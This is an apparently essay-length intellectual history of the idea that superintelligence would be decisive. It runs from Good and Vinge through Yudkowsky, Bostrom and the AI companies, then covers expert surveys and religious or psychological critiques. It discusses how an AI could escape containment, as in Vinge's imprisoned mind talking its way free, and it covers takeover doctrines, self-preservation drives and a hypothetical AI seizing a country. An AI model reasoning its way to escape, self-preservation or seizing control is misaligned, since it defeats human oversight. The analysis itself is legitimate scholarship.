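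Alan Turing came much closer to the view that intelligence is decisive. In a 1951 talk, he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. He compared this to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy their machines for fear of being replaced. Turing gave no argument that better thinking would lead to control.

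Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. Their acquaintance is well documented, though it doesn't show how much of Good's argument came from Turing. According to Good's note, reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*, he based his paper about ultraintelligent machines on talks at a conference on biocommunication in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of engineers in January 1963. He finished the final version in May 1964, though later writers usually date the paper to 1965.

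Most of Good's paper is about brains. In the abstract, he promises to take "more of the magic out of the brain" with a theory of how groups of neurons work together, which he adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. The section headings are about meaning, memory and neurons, and about four of the 58 pages discuss ultraintelligent machines and their value. Good compares his machine with "any man however clever", which resembles ranking people by intelligence, but the resemblance is not evidence that he drew on intelligence testing.

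### The word "superintelligence"

Good wrote of "ultraintelligent" machines, but the word "superintelligence" is older. Brigitte Nerlich (2024) traces it through the *Oxford English Dictionary* and newspapers in *Superintelligence: From the divine to the digital and back again*. The dictionary's first example, from 1822, refers to God. From 1839 the word could also mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and by about 1876 it could mean unusually great intellectual power.

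The earliest newspaper article Nerlich found is a 1977 review of Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*. Its hero is a journalist who secretly steers world events with the help of Domino, an AI that began as a telephone device and can now get into almost any electronic equipment. In 1981 another newspaper announced a coming debate on "creating superintelligence", which it expected people to face decades or centuries later. These dates probably reflect the database she used more than the history of the word, because such databases contain few newspapers from before the 1970s.

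According to Nerlich, the word was rare in books until about 2014, the year of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, after which its use rose sharply. She thinks its meaning is drifting back towards the divine, citing a 2024 newspaper article that calls artificial superintelligence an "inexhaustible, hyper-intelligent super-being". The resemblance to earlier uses is striking, but it doesn't show that AI researchers got their ideas from theology, or that any of them had read Budrys.

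### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vinge predicted a singularity in a short magazine piece in 1983 and set out the case for it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." He thought that without superhuman minds, people would only accumulate technical advances that they never properly absorbed.

He listed four ways in which such minds might arise. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People might join themselves so closely to computers that they became superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if the first such mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

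He bases his expectation of rapid change on a comparison with evolution. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection can test new designs on living creatures. People can imagine the result of a plan before they carry it out, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thinks machines that imagined results even faster would be as far removed from us as we are from the lower animals. He takes for granted that imagining a result can stand in for trying it, an assumption Kelly later called thinkism.

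Vinge quotes Good's argument at length, so the influence is documented. But he complains that Good didn't pursue its most disturbing consequences. He says an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good had left open whether the machine would be docile, but Vinge took the gap between people and animals as a reason to expect that we would lose control of it.

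Vinge also argues that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would feel like about 32 seconds to the masters, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He calls a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would also think in better ways, and he doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of running at high speed. Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality superintelligence is very similar.

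Science fiction was a documented influence on Vinge. Nine of the 30 sources he lists are works of fiction, two of them his own, and he cites a story by Greg Bear for the idea that everything might change within hours. He reports that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to things they couldn't describe. None of the 30 sources is about intelligence testing. He mentions tests only once, to say that someone with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any of them.

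Twelve years later Vinge was more cautious. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he calls the world after the singularity "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before, which is a weaker claim than calling it unknowable. He also suggests that the singularity might never happen, perhaps because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold increase in computing power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, and progress would feel slower and slower to the people paying for the computers.

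### The Extropians and the young Yudkowsky

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond the limits of human nature. They argued about the future on a mailing list that began in the early 1990s. On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced two new essays to the list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. He wrote that the first would drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". It also gave readers a provisional meaning of life, which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

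A blog post by Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the start of that essay as it then stood. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AIs as capable as people take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them only one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

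so their speed would become infinite four years after they matched us. From the trends of the day, Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the raw processing power of the human brain in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

Papworth compares the argument to a joke that the number of Elvis impersonators was growing so fast that a third of the world's population would soon be impersonating Elvis. The comparison is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky gave a reason for each doubling to take less time than the one before. But his calculation that the AIs' speed would become infinite in four years assumes that their thinking is the only step that takes time. If each new generation of chips also took three months to manufacture, the doublings could never come faster than one every three months. The AIs would still improve very quickly, but their speed would never become infinite.

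In December 1996, a member of the list suggested that intelligence might reach a plateau. In a reply titled *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky described a leap he called a "Perceptual Transcend", after which a mind would take in the whole of human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", as we take in a picture. He admitted he had thought of this in about thirty seconds. He called the resulting minds "Powers", also Vinge's word for the godlike minds in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). He was sure they would be ethical and wouldn't kill us.

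Vinge influenced more than Yudkowsky's vocabulary. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offers "educated guesses" about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity" and answers Max More, a founder of the Extropians, who doubted that the world would move quickly to drastically superintelligent thinkers. Yudkowsky was now making guesses about smarter beings, which he had insisted two years earlier were incomprehensible.

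Others also questioned whether we could know so little about a superhuman mind. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from More, Bostrom and several others. One participant observed that animals live alongside people by predicting only the few things about us that matter to them. We might predict a superhuman mind in the same limited way. The collection also shows that Bostrom knew Vinge's argument long before he wrote his book.

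### From incomprehensible minds to ideal reasoners

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set out the technologies and efforts needed to create a smarter-than-human intelligence. In July 2000, he and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe* describes the early institute as essentially a mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level 4". Its few subscribers included Extropians, other transhumanists and researchers interested in general-purpose AI, so the link from the Extropians to the institute is documented.

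The institute also found a better-known ally in the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued that information technology as a whole improves exponentially because each new technology takes over when the last one levels off. Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil was selling the idea that "technological progress will continue to go on exactly as it has done". He thought smarter minds would break such trends and that people would have to prepare for their arrival. Even so, according to Maisonneuve, Kurzweil became an adviser to the institute and then joined its board, and his friend Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped to fund it.

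The LessWrong Wiki's entry *Singularity* preserves Yudkowsky's later division of the field into three schools, named after Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's limit on prediction and Good's intelligence explosion. The institute's own publications sometimes treated them as one. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say that Good described an intelligence explosion and that Vinge and Kurzweil later called it the singularity. But Kurzweil's argument, unlike Good's, depends on trends in technology.

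Yudkowsky's picture of a superior mind changed in the early 2000s. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that in 2002 he thought he had stopped imagining AIs as human, yet he still looked to the brain for inspiration. He had been comparing human foresight with natural selection, which produces clever designs without foreseeing anything. He stopped looking to the brain once he had the idea of an *optimisation process*, meaning anything that steers the world towards particular outcomes, such as natural selection or a person planning a trip.

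This let him reason about a mind without knowing how it thinks, by asking what outcomes it steers towards, how well it does so, and how much it learns from each observation. Some of these questions have answers in the mathematics of ideal reasoning, for an agent with no limits. In his 2008 story about the falling apple, he measures real thinkers against Solomonoff's predictor. So by then he saw a superintelligence as an approximation to a perfect reasoner, where earlier he had thought nothing could be said about it.

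On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he says he was wrong in 1997 to argue that a superintelligence would be moral. The change had started earlier, since Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was already asking how to design a mind so that it would be benevolent. Here is roughly what he withdrew and what he kept:

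| What he wrote in the 1990s | What he wrote later |
|---|---|
| Minds smarter than ours are utterly incomprehensible | We can reason about their goals and how well they pursue them |
| Superintelligent minds will be ethical | They will be ethical only if somebody builds them that way |
| We should reach the singularity as fast as possible | We should first learn how to make such a mind safe |
| Minds far above ours are possible and would transform the world | The same |

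The last row is the subject of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, from the institute later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He complains that people who hear the word "intelligence" think of "booksmarts" and picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. When they object that success also takes charisma, he replies that they talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". When they ask where an AI would get money, he points out that the first humans had none either and that people invented it. His own example of intelligence is human beings in general, soft creatures without claws or armour who reached the Moon.

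The essay is therefore evidence against the suggestion that singularity thinkers simply took their idea of intelligence from IQ tests. Yudkowsky is comparing people with other animals, and he rejects the narrow sense of intelligence that the tests suggest to most readers. But he still treats intelligence as one power that explains everything from curing smallpox to growing wheat. He also credits the brain with things that took many people thousands of years, the step that Grace later questioned.

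### One mind or a whole economy

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks on a blog about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself and take over the world. Ten years earlier, More had raised doubts, but this was the first long dispute among people who took the idea seriously. MIRI later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.

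Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to build better tools, keep the improvements secret, and reveal itself only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

His test case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never came close to overtaking anyone, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

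Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He says most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools. He sees no reason to expect more from a small team of AI minds than from UberTool.

Hanson then listed conditions that affect the size of the best competitor's lead. The lead is larger when success depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when rivals can copy each other or share standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

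In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his later posts in the debate, Yudkowsky applies the idea to the chip maker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster ones. If they had much faster computers, he would expect chips to double in power every 17 months instead of every 18, because the engineers' own thinking limits them more than their computers do. If an AI did the engineers' job, though, better hardware or software would speed up the thinking itself. Hanson's objection still applies if the AI needs knowledge that it can't produce by thinking, such as what customers discover when they use a tool.

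*Why AI may not foom* describes another of Yudkowsky's comparisons, between self-improving AI and a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split others. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of further atoms that each one splits. If 100,000 atoms are splitting at the start, then after a thousand generations about four are still splitting if *k* is 0.99, and about two billion if it is 1.01. The comparison shows how a small difference in the return on each improvement could determine whether an AI's progress dies out or explodes. It couldn't settle the debate, because nobody knew how to measure *k* for an AI.

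Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011 and still disagreed. In his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg on the "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". In the half-century since Good's first talk on the subject in 1962, the idea had therefore spread mostly through verbal arguments and analogies, and few people can have accepted it because of a calculation.

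### Into philosophy and the AI companies

Bostrom first approached superintelligence through hardware. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, his essay from the late 1990s, estimates when computers would match the raw power of a brain. It notes that processor speeds might be doubling every twelve months, which would make computers a thousand times as fast in ten years, compared with about a hundred times at the more usual figure of eighteen months. The essay defines a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". IQ tests are not designed to measure either of these, so his definition already went beyond them to include abilities that would help a machine gain power.

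According to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Bostrom's 2014 book works out Good's argument in detail and cites Yudkowsky. Fisher and Severini credit the book with a huge influence on elite opinion about the dangers of AI. Bostrom presented the argument in the language of analytic philosophy, with definitions, distinctions and qualifications. He also gave less weight to Vinge's limit on prediction, since he spent most of the book predicting what a superintelligence would want and how it might get it.

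The idea had reached industry before then. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Hutter, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and Thiel became one of their first investors. Google bought the company in 2014. There is thus a documented connection from the psychologists' definitions, through Legg and Hutter's theory, to a founder of a large AI laboratory. The theory's influence on the laboratory's products is less clear. Many of DeepMind's early systems learned from rewards, as Hutter's ideal agent does, but engineers had used reinforcement learning for decades before that.

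Two of OpenAI's founders had praised Bostrom's book before they helped to found the company in December 2015. Elon Musk publicly recommended it in August 2014, and in February 2015 Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general-purpose AI, had helped DeepMind to get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop, but he was in a position to know why he had started the company.

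In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", as Nerlich reports. Three thousand days is a little over eight years. Vinge had earlier written an essay arguing that superintelligence could arrive within thirty years.

Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, published his account of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" a few weeks after Altman's post. He uses the word "singularity" for the belief, which he considers mistaken, that everything would change within seconds or days. His machine is much easier to describe than Vinge's because it is in effect a huge staff of brilliant people who still have to wait for cells to grow in their experiments. He could borrow from economics because he was describing workers, and economists know how to analyze the effect of adding more of them.

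Political leaders also took up the subject. In May 2023 many prominent researchers signed a short statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fisher and Severini write that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded within two weeks and presented the warning as the view of the scientists and experts. They object that experts were deeply divided over whether AI would transform society at all. They also argue that many people who stopped talking about the singularity may have kept its assumptions about where history is heading.

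Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. By then Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligence for almost thirty years, and he had found a more precise use for Vinge's idea that we can't foresee what a better mind will do. You can't predict the moves the chess engine Stockfish will make against you, but you can safely predict that you will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can likewise predict that we would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though we can't foresee how. The prediction about Stockfish is safe because both sides start with the same pieces. When strong players started a rook ahead of Leela, another chess engine, and had plenty of time to think, the result was much harder to predict.

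## What surveys and interviews show about who holds the belief

Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have published their views, but most people who work on AI haven't, and surveys reach many more of them. But the questions are usually about when AI will match people and how dangerous it will be, and the answers don't show whether someone thinks intelligence is decisive. A person may fear AI because a dictator could use it, and someone who thinks a superintelligence would be all-powerful may expect it to be kind.

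### Danger and dates

In October 2025, the pollster YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought the same about AI destroying humanity. The 63% figure may overstate how many people believe intelligence is decisive, because some respondents could have been thinking of software that spreads like a virus, which can be hard to control without being clever.

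Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median researcher saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The question didn't specify how this would happen.

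The researchers also gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the organisers aren't sure why the dates are 56 years apart. The gap is a good reason not to rely on the wording of any one question.

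Earlier editions included two questions about what happens after machines match people. In 2022, the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of matching them. The median chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, perhaps tenfold, was 80%. Most of these researchers therefore seemed to think that abilities far above human level are possible and that better thinking would bring results, but neither question covered who would be in charge.

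The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, and many of its questions are about dates and test scores. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. A broader question, reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is more relevant to the returns to intelligence. The panel's median expert thought that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". That is a large effect, but it doesn't imply that AI would take control, since electricity might also count as a technology of the century.

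The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies behind such answers. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics. They rated nine statements, which Field had taken from objections that AI researchers raised in earlier interviews. Here are five of them:

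| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The statement about turning AIs off comes closest to measuring the decisive-intelligence view, because someone who rejects it may think a clever machine would outwit its owners. But someone could also reject it because they think the owners would refuse to shut down a profitable product.

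Only 21% of respondents knew *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. This is the prediction that advanced AIs will tend to seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goals are. People who knew it better were less likely to think the risks are overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The data support this only weakly. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in some cases one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might be dangerous, their views hardly changed. We'd expect that if familiarity were partly a result of concern, although five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of exposure.

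### The reasons speakers give

Long interviews give people room to explain themselves. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests often talk for two or three hours and include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used language models to do most of the reading:

1. The models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI.
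2. Two models separately split each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, including premises the guest had left unsaid. A third model settled the differences between them.
3. The models compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for premises that couldn't both be true.
4. They then grouped arguments that relied on the same story about causes and effects.

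The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. About 40% of the basic disagreements between their arguments were over what causes what, 26% over forecasts, 19% over present facts and 11% over values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be terrible, but LeCun expects machines to improve gradually and thinks well-behaved AIs could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

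The Forecasting Research Institute had brought sceptics and worried experts together for months of structured discussion, but the two sides barely moved closer. Koçak and colleagues write that this adversarial collaboration, which Rosenberg and colleagues described in 2025, also traced the dispute to causes and forecasts more than to morals.

One of the pessimistic stories comes close to stating the decisive-intelligence view. In this story, AI soon surpasses people, who can't control it, bargain with it or resist it because a vastly more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. Koçak and colleagues found this story in six arguments by four speakers. The counts for all 32 pessimistic stories add up to 115, so this one accounts for about 5% of the total. The most common story, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals pushes humanity aside, appears in 14 arguments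 by 12 speakers.

Six is probably too low a count of believers. The more popular story, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals pushes humanity aside, also seems to require a large advantage in ability, because humanity would have to be unable to stop it. Speakers often leave such steps out, and someone who finds it obvious that the cleverer side wins may never say so. The models classified about a third of all the causal premises in the podcasts as unstated.

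Some optimists also expect great things from intelligence. Five speakers argued that superintelligent AI would save us from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Three others rejected the link between intelligence and danger, arguing that a machine can be highly intelligent and still be under human control. A person's estimate of the risk therefore doesn't reliably show whether they think intelligence is decisive.

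These numbers warrant some caution. Two doctoral students checked the extraction of 200 arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later grouping that produced the count of six. The sample also includes only people Fridman wanted to interview.

### Three doctrines

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort published statements by what the speakers expect superintelligence to do:

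| Doctrine | What superintelligence does | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Gives its first owner overwhelming power | The owner |
| Extinction | Escapes human control | The machine |
| Replacement | AI does much of our work but doesn't transform the world that deeply | People, though perhaps fewer of them |

People who hold the dominance doctrine agree with those who hold the extinction doctrine about how powerful the machine would be, but disagree about whether its owners could control it. Both groups are therefore close to the decisive-intelligence view. People who hold the replacement doctrine reject that view, though they may still expect AI to do nearly all paid work.

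In the dominance doctrine, intelligence is decisive because it produces other resources. An AI that can do AI research would turn a small lead into a large one, then design weapons, missile defences, drone swarms and automated factories. Amadori and colleagues quote a strategy paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, which compares the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Cortés's victory, however, depended on weapons, disease and allies at least as much as on intelligence.

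Amadori and colleagues selected statements to illustrate each doctrine and didn't count how many experts hold it. They also say many experts hedge between doctrines.

### Inside the companies

Some evidence suggests that people at the leading AI companies expect more from machine intelligence than academics do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that machines might come to improve themselves repeatedly, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may expect more because they know more about the latest systems, and they may also have joined these companies because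 they already expected a great deal from AI.

Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, made the boldest statement, that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. He said this in one of the video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade had released 12 of its 22 interviews and acknowledges that the interviews aren't representative. It found interviewees through its own contacts, and many of the interviewees worked on safety.

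### Does Amodei believe in superintelligence?

Even people who expect very capable AI soon can disagree about what it could do. In one online argument, a writer claimed that Amodei probably doesn't believe in superintelligence, even though Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Several readers objected that such a country already counts as superintelligent under Bostrom's definition. The writer meant the stronger belief that a vast lead in intelligence would quickly get around limits that seem fundamental to us and produce results that look like magic, such as machines built atom by atom well within a couple of decades.

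The writer also reported that several Anthropic employees had described Amodei as less convinced about superintelligence than they were, and another participant got the same impression from staff. This is hearsay from unnamed employees, and the writer was paraphrasing them.

Amodei's own words are better evidence. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence" and doubted that a "Machine God" would do much better than 100 million geniuses at problems like those in biology. But later in the interview he said that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go to Mars, build automated factories and start its own society. So some of the limits he has in mind may come from wanting people to keep up with the changes.

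One participant suggested separating three questions: how intelligent machines can become, how much the world resists change, and whether a powerful AI and the people around it would choose to hold back. The participant guessed that the main disagreement was about the world's resistance to change. If so, both sides accept that somebody can build a mind far better than ours, but they disagree about how much it could get done.

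Amodei's critics argued that human ability varies a lot even though every brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, so returns to intelligence should start to diminish only far above the human level. One added that the laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle a machine that knows them needs few experiments. Another participant replied that the laws don't specify initial conditions, so a machine that had deduced all of physics would still have to find out what a dog is.

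Amadori and colleagues, by contrast, quote Amodei as a source for the dominance doctrine, because he wrote that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable advantage for a country. There's no contradiction, because better AI could decide which of two countries with similar armies and economies comes out ahead, even if intelligence alone couldn't beat a much richer opponent.

### Who answers

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey, and only about 10% of the researchers replied. Among those who answered the questions about extinction or loss of power, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. If researchers with this level of concern were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the share among everyone invited would be about 34%. The organisers of the 2023 edition found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but they couldn't know the opinions of people who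 didn't answer. Portfolio adds that the latest survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on.

An audience can differ from AI researchers by far more than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The questions were worded slightly differently and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

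### A question that would ask it directly

Larger samples wouldn't help much if nobody asks whether intelligence beats other resources. A better question would fix the machine's abilities and its resources separately, and define intelligence so that it doesn't already include power. For example:

> Imagine an AI system that is far better than the best teams of human experts at reasoning, learning and prediction in every field. It has $1 million, rented computers and no legal authority. It tries to take control of a large country. The government knows about it, opposes it, and has its usual army, money and laboratories, as well as today's AI tools. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the system will control the country ten years later?

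Researchers could give other randomly chosen groups the same question with one detail changed. The machine might be only as good as the best human expert, or it might start with $1 trillion and the support of half the army. If the average answer for the far better machine is 90% when it starts with $1 million and 95% when it starts with $1 trillion, respondents mostly think intelligence is decisive. If the answers are 10% and 70%, they think what the machine starts with matters much more.

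A second question should ask how likely it is that anyone will build such a machine by a given date. Otherwise, people who think the machine is impossible might answer 0% to everything, and the survey couldn't distinguish them from people who think the government would win. Asking respondents what would stop the machine would also help, because someone who answers "the government would switch off its computers" has a different view from someone who answers "it would need years of experiments".

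## Sociological and psychological explanations of the belief

People give reasons in surveys and podcasts for thinking that intelligence decides outcomes, but critics often suspect that the belief has another cause, such as religion, vanity or money. It is easy to suspect this of people we disagree with, so we should ask how the proposed cause would produce the belief and what we would expect to see if it did.

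### A religious inheritance

In early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, believers feel out of place in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live there. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Geraci (2008) finds the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, thought that people might copy their minds into machines and spread to the stars, while other machines might consume anyone who stayed on Earth too long.

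*Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, ThePrint's extract from a later book by Geraci, traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology. In Geraci's account, people who no longer expected God to transform the world came to expect machines to do it.

Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, applies a similar idea to the word "superintelligence" in *A Superlative Schema* (2007). Theologians have long struggled to explain how God could be all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good at the same time. If God already knows everything that will happen, for instance, it is hard to see how God could do anything else. Carrico thinks that believers in transcendent technology turn these impossible attributes into ones that sound achievable:

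| Attribute of God | Technological version | Practical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Well-supported beliefs, including those of science |
| Omnipotence | Greatly extended powers, especially a very long life | Healthcare that people consent to |
| Perfect goodness | Superabundance | Public investment and private enterprise for the general welfare |

He says that the religious ideas supply the passion and the practical ones supply whatever sense the technological versions make.

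The evidence for these explanations is mostly resemblance, which can have other causes. Anyone who expects an enormous change soon will probably sound urgent and divide history into before and after. Ray Kurzweil evidently noticed the likeness, because he put a joking picture of himself as an end-times street preacher into one of his books, but that doesn't show that the likeness explains his beliefs. A commenter under Carrico's post warned against calling people cultists merely because they think human-level AI is likely this century and would matter a great deal.

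In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argues that people hold the belief for the consolation it offers. He says that imagining a godlike machine lets even committed atheists enjoy "the comforts of faith", and he counts four ways in which it offers them immortality. If people hold the belief for this reason, they should find the consoling parts hardest to give up. But Yudkowsky gave up the consoling idea that superintelligent minds would be ethical and kept the rest of the belief.

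A defender of the religious explanation could reply that Yudkowsky only moved from salvation to damnation, since apocalyptic religion includes both. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* applies the explanation to people who expect AI to destroy us. But if hope and dread both count as evidence for the explanation, neither tests it much. Carrico's version has a similar problem. A writer who calls the machine all-knowing openly confirms it, and writers who deny this, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, can be counted as disowning the religious idea that motivates them.

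A comparison between cultures would be more informative. If the belief comes from Christian ideas about the end of the world, it should be less common among equally well-informed researchers from other traditions. Geraci's book makes a similar comparison between India and the United States, but the two countries also differ in wealth and in the size of their AI companies. Anyone making this comparison would also have to choose the groups carefully, because Buddhist texts, too, foretell an age without war or want, in which people live for 80,000 years.

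### Clever people and cleverness

Cegłowski's second explanation is that believers, many of whom he finds "freakishly smart", are like nine-year-olds in a tent who mistake their own shadows for a monster outside. He thinks they imagine how a godlike intelligence would behave and then start to behave that way themselves. Bostrom's six superpowers look to him like a checklist that some people in Silicon Valley are already working through.

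The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), suggests that successful people credit their success to a trait they are proud of, then imagine a future in which having more of it brings more success. He thinks strength, cunning and beauty tempt people in the same way as intelligence does. He adds that many people with record IQs have had sad or unimpressive lives.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus similarly complains that smart people, especially those who like convoluted thought experiments, tend to believe that being smart gives them power over others, or should. He says a machine mastermind appeals to them because it suffers few of the indignities that nerds endure. His counterexample is Vladimir Putin, whom many people thought clever before he invaded Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned the invasion largely in secret, and his spies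 and officers told him what he wanted to hear.

The Putin story is an argument that the belief is false, and doesn't help explain why people hold it. The argument is also limited, because Putin had cut himself off from people who would have corrected him, and a machine might not make that mistake. Elkus accepts that such objections don't decisively refute the stories about AI taking over.

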